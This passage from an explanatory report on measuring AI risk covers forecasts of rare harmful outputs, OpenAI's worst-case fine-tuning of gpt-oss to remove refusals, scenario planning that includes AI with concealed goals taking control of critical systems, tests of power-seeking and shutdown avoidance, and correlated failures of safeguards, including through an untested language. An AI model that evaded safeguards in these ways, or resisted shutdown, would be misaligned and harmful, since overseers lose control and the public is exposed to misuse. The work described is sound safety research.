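The logarithms are natural ones, and a higher score means a higher probability. The conversion spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch together near zero. They then rely on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate, for example, the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician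 Emil Gumbel. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, this pattern gives a straight line at the high end:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

The forecast for a deployment of *n* queries is the score *Q*(*n*) that one query in *n* exceeds. By definition, *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*, and the logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*. Substituting this into the line gives

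−log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*

and therefore

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The formula in Jones and colleagues' paper has log *n* − *b* instead of log *n* + *b*. This appears to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line above it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later paper on the same method, has the plus sign.

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Drawing the line through these two points, instead of fitting it to ten, keeps the arithmetic simple and gives *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5.

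| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | The same as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) | 10^−1.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) | 10^−1.19 |

Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. On this forecast, a model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would comply about one time in 15 with the riskiest of a million queries. With the printed minus sign, the formula would give a probability of compliance above 98 percent even for the riskiest of 100 queries, where the measured probability was one in a million.

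The example also shows how sensitive the forecast is to its few data points. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5 to 2.6 percent. At one in 5,000, the forecast would rise to about 14 percent. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

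Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had an AI system write 100,000 queries. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample and used it to predict the highest score.

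The straight-line method had an average error of 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 50. The bell curve's average error was 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If both results cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average to bring the average error up to 1.7. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where even a huge relative error makes little practical difference. Still, a developer who sees a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones.

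The straight-line forecasts were usually cautious, meaning they overestimated the risk. They underestimated it 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. An unbiased method would do so about half the time. For aggregate risk, the straight-line method had an average error of 1.3 with samples of 1,000, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve.

To make these measurements practical, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence. A model could give the same information in other words, so they ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a key term. The average logarithmic error fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no query in the test produced the term more than half the time, but a query in the larger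 set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75 percent of those cases, but the developer would have had no warning in the rest.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a business might give an assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On average, the method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve's forecast. This result may not carry over to AI agents, because choosing between two options is much simpler than acting over several hours with access to a company's files.

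In all these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. The simulated attackers also didn't learn from their failures, although real ones do. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, while popular systems receive billions a day. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out, although Jones and colleagues correctly point out that going further takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale.

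### When the test lacks a whole kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real people's messages, using those marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was less than ten times as large as the first. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical.

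Chance variation in the highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may account for the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. If the true tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. It will tend to be too low if the deployment contains a rare and risky kind of query that the test set lacks. The queries in Jones and colleagues' experiments came from an AI system following a fixed set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than messages from the public, and a missing kind would have been less of a problem.

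Suppose one customer in 50,000 writes to the pharmacy chain's assistant in a mixture of two languages, and the assistant gives half of these customers dangerous advice. A test of 1,000 real questions has only a 2 percent chance of including such a customer, while a million questions would include about 20 and produce about ten dangerous answers. If the test includes none of these customers, better statistics cannot reveal the problem, because the other questions contain no information about it.

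Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, measure how wrong the forecast is, and train the model to reduce that error without becoming riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, the typical reduction was a factor of 3.3. The approach is promising for failures developers already know how to look for, but it probably helps much less with kinds of query nobody has thought of, because somebody has to collect the rare inputs before the model can train on them.

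In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid long extrapolations by approaching a rare event in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those that produced the worst behaviour, and generate new prompts similar to them. They repeat this until the behaviour is as severe as the event they are studying. If they keep the worst tenth of the prompts each time, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 answers from a model. The method doesn't require access to a model's internal workings, so they could apply it to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4.

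The probability, however, depends on how the researchers generate prompts. Eshra and colleagues build theirs from random points in a mathematical space of word fragments, so the prompts don't resemble what real users write. They say their results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. The behaviours they measured, far too long or repetitive answers, were also fairly mild. Angell and colleagues note that *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly tested its methods on the readability of stories written by a small model. These techniques may well find other kinds of rare output, but few researchers have tested them on serious harms.

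Angell and colleagues combined their estimates for harmful requests with extreme value theory, and their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the set used for the forecast. They also divided the 7,725 reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both sets.

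### What a determined misuser could achieve

All these forecasts treat queries as random draws from some pool. A determined attacker instead searches for whatever works, and with some systems can change the model itself. This is a particular concern with open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The developer can't monitor how people use them or withdraw them once others have copies. Testers learn little about such a model by measuring how often the released version refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker can train it to stop refusing.

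*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find the most harm a misuser could do with its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. The company trained one version to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, and further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars and could collect specialised data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

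Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of other models, because an attacker who can already get the same help elsewhere gains little from a new release. They used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's services. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

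The altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, often by a small margin. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated company network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

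The study is a much better guide to misuse than a count of refusals, but its result is only a lower bound on the highest score anyone could reach. An attacker with the same skills and resources as OpenAI's researchers can reach the same score, and someone else may reach a higher one. Establishing an upper bound would require showing that no other method could do better, which no finite number of attempts can show.

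Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case for several reasons. Their training data were limited and, for cybersecurity, included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing work among several AI agents. They also didn't try to restore the hazardous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study stopped when OpenAI had to make a decision, but attackers can keep trying such improvements for years after a release, with better tools each year.

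How much this matters depends on the attacker. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, and preparing some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the study probably overestimated the danger from a lone amateur in 2025. A government with its own AI researchers might have done better than OpenAI did. Attackers can also make up for a lack of skill by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses in private can make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably attract attention.

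Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but tested rival open-weight models without it, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. For a single release, that error is on the side of caution. But judging each release against existing open-weight models can permit a large increase in danger over many releases. If every developer may exceed the best existing open-weight model by 3 points on some test, ten releases can add 30 points without any one of them seeming significant. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

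## How do analysts describe disasters that have never happened?

Analysts describe AI disasters that have never happened by writing scenarios, mostly with methods developed for nuclear war and the oil market. They have no existing system to test and no past measurements to extrapolate for a disaster that depends on what companies, criminals and governments do over several years.

At RAND in the 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold, because he had no record of such wars to study. He borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making. Pierre Wack later brought the method to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s his team gave managers a story in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped, shortly before this happened in 1973. The episode made scenario planning famous, but people remember it because it succeeded, so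 it is weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

Suppose a city plans to let an AI system decide which ambulance goes to which emergency. Its planners can vary the factors they are least sure of to see which combinations are dangerous. They can also describe how events might unfold from the day the system starts, or imagine a night when no ambulance comes and work backwards to the causes.

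### Varying a few critical uncertainties

Planners who use this method list the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, choose a few possible outcomes for each, and combine them. They then discard combinations that contradict themselves and write a story for some of the rest. The ambulance planners might choose to vary whether an attacker can disable the system and whether dispatchers keep practising the old manual procedure. This gives four combinations. In the worst, an attacker disables the system and nobody remembers how to work without it. Either problem alone would be manageable, so planners who considered them one at a time could miss the danger.

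The Government Office for Science built the 2026 edition of its *AI Scenarios 2030* from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops and can use the best models, how secure AI is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. The 2023 edition treated displacement as part of adoption. The office separated them after feedback from reviewers, since a widely used tool may replace few workers. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. The five published scenarios follow three paths of technical progress.

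| Scenario | AI progress to 2030 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Fake media and hostile campaigns erode trust, but defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Attackers exploit widely available models and generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Some workers lose their jobs, and countries struggle to verify that others follow safety standards |
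| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI systems with concealed goals gain significant control over critical systems |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best commercial ones, which means many more people can misuse them. An analyst who extended only the capability trend could not have distinguished these scenarios.

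Because the scores are relative, even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario describes a complete halt in progress. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, though it warns that cost, law or public distrust could prevent this.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The think tank began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for policy decisions and were as causally independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a measurable answer. For example, safeguards against misuse count as sufficient if they prevent any misuse that kills more than a million people, causes over $100 billion in damage or changes election outcomes by more than 3 percent.

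Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre for Future Generations reduced that number by excluding pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It assumed, for instance, that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could greatly speed up its own development. The centre describes four such exclusions. If each removes every combination it covers, 210 of the 512 remain. The centre's staff then arrived at about ten storylines, mainly by grouping similar futures. This grouping is a matter of judgement and could have produced a different set of storylines.

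The centre also made its set of scenarios darker by leaving out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. This is reasonable for people preparing for trouble, though it means readers cannot judge how likely a bad future is by counting the bad scenarios. Like the British office, the centre deliberately gave no likelihoods.

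Outside critics can widen a set of scenarios. The centre consulted 20 experts and excluded people with direct ties to industry. Its first draft assumed that a race between states would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was more plausible, so the centre wrote both endings.

### Telling the story forward

A forward narrative starts from present conditions. The author asks what each person or organisation would probably do next, works out the result, and uses it as the starting point for the next period. In the ambulance story, the system works well for six months, so the city cuts the number of dispatchers. A year later, half of those who remain have never assigned an ambulance by hand. Then a software update fails on New Year's Eve. The four combinations already included this disaster, but the story shows how the city could reach it through decisions that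 each seemed sensible.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, and many of them share a beginning. In "Plateau", AI progress has slowed by 2027, and a fictional company makes a last attempt at a better model, using five times more computing power than anyone has used for a public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better. Investment collapses, but people have time to adapt, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other ending, the model succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack small companies and local governments. It is hard to see from a list of uncertainties that technical success could lead to the worse outcome.

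The best-known forward narrative about AI is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. It describes how a fictional American company automates its own research until its AI systems surpass humans at every cognitive task. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback.

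*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, eight to 14 players spend four hours on a situation set in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, and a few have ended in a world war. The players can make moves that a single author would not have thought of. But the games all start from the same crisis, so the number that end badly is weak evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

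The evidence behind *AI 2027* is much weaker from 2027 onwards. Up to the end of 2026, the AI Futures Project relied heavily on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the group had to guess how much steeper the trends would become. It thought progress that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than described. The story remains just as specific, so readers who skip the explanatory notes may not realise that the later dates are much less certain.

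Unlike the work of the British office and the Brussels centre, *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict what would happen, so it is partly a forecast, and people can compare its dates with events. Its authors did not expect all of it to come true. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates were somewhat later, meaning they thought it more likely than not that this would happen after 2027. The story originally ended in a "race", and they added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that branches off from the same point.

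### Working backwards from a disaster

Analysts who work backwards begin by defining the disaster precisely. They ask what must have been true just before it, then what must have caused each of those conditions, and continue until they reach something that exists today or that somebody could watch for. Suppose no ambulance reaches anyone in the city for six hours. One possible reason is that nobody could assign ambulances to calls, which means both the AI system and the manual procedure must have failed. The manual procedure could fail because dispatchers were out of practice, or because the city keeps its list of crews on the same server as the AI system. The planners now have a reason to check the server, which the four combinations and the story about New Year's Eve would not have given them.

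Engineers draw such chains of causes as fault trees, to which they can add probabilities. The method's weakness is that someone has to think of the disaster first. A forward narrative can end somewhere its author did not expect, and *AI 2027* says it was written without aiming for any particular ending.

Carpenter and colleagues show how working backwards can reveal ways to prevent an attack. In one invented scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people travel in the contaminated cars. The attack requires the AI system to answer the request, the terrorist to get into a suitable laboratory, and nobody to notice in time. The AI company or the government could monitor such requests, and security agencies could respond by checking laboratories or warning passengers. Carpenter and colleagues want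 scenarios to include at least one step where a different action would have prevented the loss. Planners can't act on a scenario without such a step, even though it may be true.

### Adding imagined disasters to the estimate

Insurers and regulators usually also want a number. If they calculate it only from past losses, they assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. For example, a town might build its flood wall to the height of the highest flood on record, even though that flood was itself higher than any before it.

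*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to include events that people have imagined but never observed in risk estimates. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or part of a government, writes a detailed account of one disaster. Underwriters, who set insurance prices, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. They also keep updating their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines both sets of estimates, publishes the result with the story, and begins another story, so each round adds one event to those already imagined.

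The model for describing a disaster that has never happened is an American terrorism-insurance form about a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. The form specifies the size of the bomb, the direction of the wind and the area of contamination, so that every insurer estimates the cost of the same event. Insurers do not have to give a probability, and they have no comparable records from which to calculate one, but Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate that as well.

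In the simplest version of their calculation, the expected yearly loss is

*L* = *λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*ξ*ₙ

Here *λ* is the average number of times a type of event happens each year, *ξ* is its average cost, and the sum covers both observed and imagined events. Suppose an insurer covers companies against failures of automated systems. In ten years it has recorded two incidents, at an average cost of $1 million. The observed events therefore have an expected loss of 0.2 × 1, or $0.2 million a year. The insurer then commissions three scenarios, and underwriters give each a 1 percent chance per year and a cost of $100 million. Each adds 0.01 × 100, or $1 million a year, so the total rises to $3.2 million, 16 times the original estimate.

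Almost 94 percent of the new total comes from events that have never happened, and it depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

| Yearly probability of each imagined event | Expected loss from imagined events | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.03 million | $0.23 million |
| 0.1% | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| 1% | $3 million | $3.2 million |
| 5% | $15 million | $15.2 million |

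Waiting for evidence would not help the insurer much. If each of the three disasters has a 1 percent chance per year, there is a 74 percent chance that none will happen in ten years. If each has a 0.1 percent chance per year, that rises to 97 percent. A decade without any of these disasters is likely in both cases, so the insurer would learn little from it about which figure is right.

The total also depends on how the agency divides the possibilities into scenarios. If the three scenarios are versions of one disaster that has a 1 percent chance overall, the insurer has counted it three times, and the correct total is $1.2 million. Carpenter and colleagues note that analysts can add categories together only if they don't overlap. Overlap is harder to avoid in AI scenarios than in scenarios about car bombs in different cities, because a single stolen model could lead to a power cut, a bank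 failure and an epidemic.

Carpenter and colleagues also prove that an analyst who ignores imagined events will underestimate the expected loss. But they measure the shortfall against their own procedure's estimate, not the true risk, and they assume that underwriters' mistakes about the size of losses average out to zero. If each imagined disaster in the example really has a 0.01 percent chance, the true expected loss is $0.23 million. The insurer that ignored the scenarios would estimate $0.2 million, which is much closer than $3.2 million. The proof therefore shows that speculation improves the estimate only if the underwriters are roughly right on average. It is not known whether they would be for AI, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the best way to find out is to try it.

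### Why scenario writers should not set the odds

Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is in a poor position to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want different people to write the scenarios and estimate the probabilities, as with the terrorism form. The underwriters can then doubt a frightening story and give it a probability close to zero. If they reduce the 1 percent in the example to 0.05 percent, the expected loss falls from $3.2 million to $0.35 million. The separation probably helps the writers too, because they can describe a strange disaster without defending it as likely.

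This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the people who write the scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues consider the case where they are not, and where a regulator bans or delays any technology whose estimated risk exceeds some threshold. One exaggerated estimate could then trigger a ban that the regulator would not have imposed without seeing the scenario. In their model, this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute the mistake. A government that commissions a single alarming scenario and acts on it immediately is therefore especially exposed to this error.

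Employing separate people also does not make their opinions independent, because writers and underwriters may read the same news and fear the same things, and a vivid story can influence anyone who reads it. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour events that are dramatic or similar to ones they already know, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This seems right for finding weaknesses but doubtful for estimating the expected loss, since a biased probability can make the estimate worse.

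The model also treats disasters as independent, although real ones often come in clusters. After someone discovers a new way to break into a common program, several attacks may follow within days. Clustering does not change the average yearly loss if the long-run frequency stays the same, but it makes the worst years much worse, which can bankrupt an insurer. Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because attackers can read them. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful goals might choose actions nobody had prepared for, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

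### Whether detail makes a scenario less useful

The main objection to scenarios is that they invite the conjunction fallacy. Even if each of a story's ten steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. *AI 2027* is vulnerable to this objection because it has far more than ten steps, from the theft of a model to a vote by a committee.

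Defenders of scenarios reply that each one stands for a class of similar paths. Planners care about the outcome, so it hardly matters whether a spy steals the model in February or a hacker steals it in June if the consequences are the same. Suppose that whenever one of the ten steps fails, there is a 50 percent chance that some other event has the same result. The chance of getting past each stage is then 90 percent instead of 80, and the chance of reaching the final outcome is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, compared with 11 percent for the exact story.

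This is a good reply when the alternative paths exist, but the author has to show that they do. If the disaster depends on one unusual decision that nothing else could replace, the whole class of disasters is barely more probable than the particular story. An agency can check whether detail has misled underwriters by asking one group for the probability of a general event, such as any theft of an advanced model this year, and another group for the probability of a particular theft described in full. If the second figure is higher, the detail has probably distorted somebody's judgement.

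Scenarios can also lead people to treat a possible disaster as if it were probable, especially when the imagined loss is enormous. If the insurer in the example added a fourth scenario with a $1 trillion loss and a yearly probability of one in 100,000, the expected loss would rise by $10 million a year, three times the total for everything else. A writer could always make the disaster large enough to outweigh the rest of the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to impose the strictest possible rules just because an exercise concluded with the end of the world. They want any exercise with such an ending to also consider how people would probably respond.

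People who use scenarios to test plans can answer both objections better, because they do not need the story to be likely. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The team believes that many proposals for managing advanced AI fail this test. If a government plans to shut down any AI system that behaves dangerously, for example, the writer has to decide who notices the behaviour, who has the authority to order the shutdown, and what happens to the hospitals that use the system. If nobody has that authority, the plan has a serious gap, even if the rest of the story is unlikely. A story in which the policy succeeds is much weaker evidence, since a skilled writer can usually make a policy succeed in a story.

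The city likewise doesn't need to know the probability of a breakdown to discover that its list of crews is on the wrong server, and moving the list costs almost nothing. A second control room would cost millions, so before building one, the city needs at least a rough idea of how often both systems would fail and how many people would die.

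## How are a probability and a size of loss put on a scenario?

Before the city builds a second ambulance control room, it needs a risk model of how dispatching could fail and what would follow. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into two tasks, first setting out how harm could come about, then estimating how likely each path is and how much damage it would do. They find that most published work on AI treats these tasks separately. Developers tend to measure only what an AI model can do, but a capability score is just one input to a risk model and is not an estimate of deaths or dollars lost.

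### From causes to consequences

The city's planners have already worked backwards from a night when nobody can assign ambulances to two failures that must coincide: the AI system is down, and the manual procedure doesn't work. With a fault tree, they can turn these causes into a probability. Suppose a faulty update brings the system down in 10 percent of years and an attacker does so in 5 percent. Either is enough, so the chance of a breakdown in a given year is

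1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.05) = 14.5%

Suppose also that the manual procedure fails 28 percent of the time, because dispatchers are out of practice or can't find the list of crews. The scenario requires both failures, so the planners multiply 0.145 by 0.28 and get about 4.1 percent a year.

An event tree starts from the disaster and branches into what could happen next. For example, a neighbouring city might take over the calls. If it can't, engineers might restore the system within six hours.

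| What follows the outage | Chance | Deaths | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbouring city takes over quickly | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| It can't, but engineers restore the system within six hours | 24% | 10 | 2.4 |
| It can't, and the outage lasts longer | 6% | 50 | 3.0 |

An outage therefore kills 6.1 people on average. With a 4.1 percent chance of an outage each year, the city should expect about 0.25 deaths a year, or one every four years. Half of that average comes from the outcome in the last row, which has about a one in 400 chance of happening in any year. If the planners gave the city council only the average, the council would not learn that the plan has to cope with a night on which 50 people die.

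### Where the estimates come from

Engineers call this kind of analysis probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), it became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. To assess a power network, analysts can divide it into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates according to how the parts are connected.

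An AI system has no such parts with known failure rates. Developers also retrain and replace it, so last year's failures may be a poor guide to this year's version. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an advanced system may also fail in a way that is missing from the diagram, for example by meeting its stated goal in a way its designers did not foresee. They therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100", and a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each band. A band is less precise than a single figure, but it shows readers how uncertain the assessor is.

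When there are no data, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from people who know the subject. The organiser words each question precisely so that everyone interprets it the same way. Each expert then privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with reasons. In the Delphi method, the organiser shows everyone the anonymous answers and lets them revise their own over several rounds. These revisions remove disagreements that came from misreading the question, but they can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

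The analyst then has to carry the uncertainty in each link through to the final answer. Suppose a scenario has five links, each known only to have a probability between 1 and 10 percent. Multiplying the lowest values gives one in 10 billion, and multiplying the highest gives one in 100,000. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value for each link from its range, multiplies the five, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it picks the values independently, and evenly on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90 percent of the results span a factor of about 135. This range is much narrower than the one between the extremes because a high value for one link often offsets a low value for another.

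That narrowing depends on the errors being unrelated. An expert who is too pessimistic about one link is probably too pessimistic about the others. If all five values rise and fall together, the middle 90 percent span a factor of about 30,000. A simulation can therefore produce a narrow range simply because the analyst set it to pick each value separately.

### Failures with a shared cause

The city's planners made a similar assumption of independence when they multiplied 14.5 percent by 28 percent to get 4.1 percent. If the list of crews is still on the AI system's server, a broken server disables both the system and the manual procedure, and the true chance of an outage is higher than 4.1 percent. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. Overlooking it is probably the most serious mistake an analyst can make in a risk model,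 because it can make a system with many safeguards look hundreds of times safer than it is.

Suppose an AI company has five safeguards against dangerous requests. It trains the model to refuse, filters the questions, filters the answers, checks who its customers are, and has staff review suspicious conversations. Each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail on the same request is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

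Now suppose that 10 percent of requests are in a language the company hardly tested, and that each safeguard fails half the time on these. For each safeguard to have the same overall failure rate as before, it must fail about 5.6 percent of the time on the rest. The chance that all five fail is then

0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9 × 0.056⁵ ≈ 0.0031

This is about 0.3 percent, or roughly 300 times the first answer, even though each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of requests were in the untested language, the joint figure would still be about 30 times the independent one, too large a gap for the independent calculation to be useful.

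The company couldn't discover this by testing its safeguards one at a time, since each would show the expected 10 percent failure rate. It would have to send the same requests through all five. With a joint failure rate of 0.3 percent, there would be about a 96 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 such requests would get through. If the failures were independent, the chance would be about 1 percent.

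Adding safeguards also helps less than the company might expect. A sixth safeguard of the same kind would cut the joint failure rate to a tenth if failures were independent, but only to half with the shared cause. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use the untested language every time, which raises the chance that a request gets past all five safeguards to 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

Analysts can represent a known shared cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event for each state of its causes. Here it would list a failure rate of 50 percent for the untested language and 5.6 percent for the others. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has identified the language as a cause. But the diagram omits any shared cause that nobody has thought of, so a very small probability that many safeguards will fail together deserves suspicion even when the analyst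 can't name anything that connects them.

### A full case: computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, is probably the most thorough public attempt to estimate the cost of an AI scenario. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. The report estimates how much more damage worms that destroy or lock data would do each year if AI helped many more people to build them. It counts only economic losses, not deaths or political consequences.

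#### Past losses as anchors

The estimate starts from two attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Records of earlier worms are close to useless for this purpose. At a single US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and a later dataset lists $65 billion.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found one academic study with a published method. It combined $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies with an estimated $7.3 billion in revenue lost by firms further down their supply chains. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices. That may be too high, because rivals probably gained some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national economy, gives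 only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

The evidence for WannaCry's cost is weaker still. The source's upper limit, about $4 billion, assumes that each infected computer cost as much as in NotPetya. Its summary uses a figure of about $1 billion, scaled up from the costs to English hospitals.

#### From $10 billion to $100 billion

The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks could both have done more damage than they did. A researcher found a way to halt most of WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it mainly at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti use four methods to estimate what unrestrained versions would have cost in 2017.

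| Starting point | Implied loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes steady doubling and no response from defenders |
| NotPetya costs the world the share of output that a minister claimed for Ukraine | $408 billion | Nobody can verify the claim |
| NotPetya destroys the share of the world's computers that an official claimed for Ukraine | $25 billion | Counts only replacement computers |
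| Three scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Parts of the calculation are unexplained |

The third figure, $25 billion, appears to be a mistake. Five percent of 2 billion computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion. The corrected figure is closer to the others and doesn't change the conclusion.

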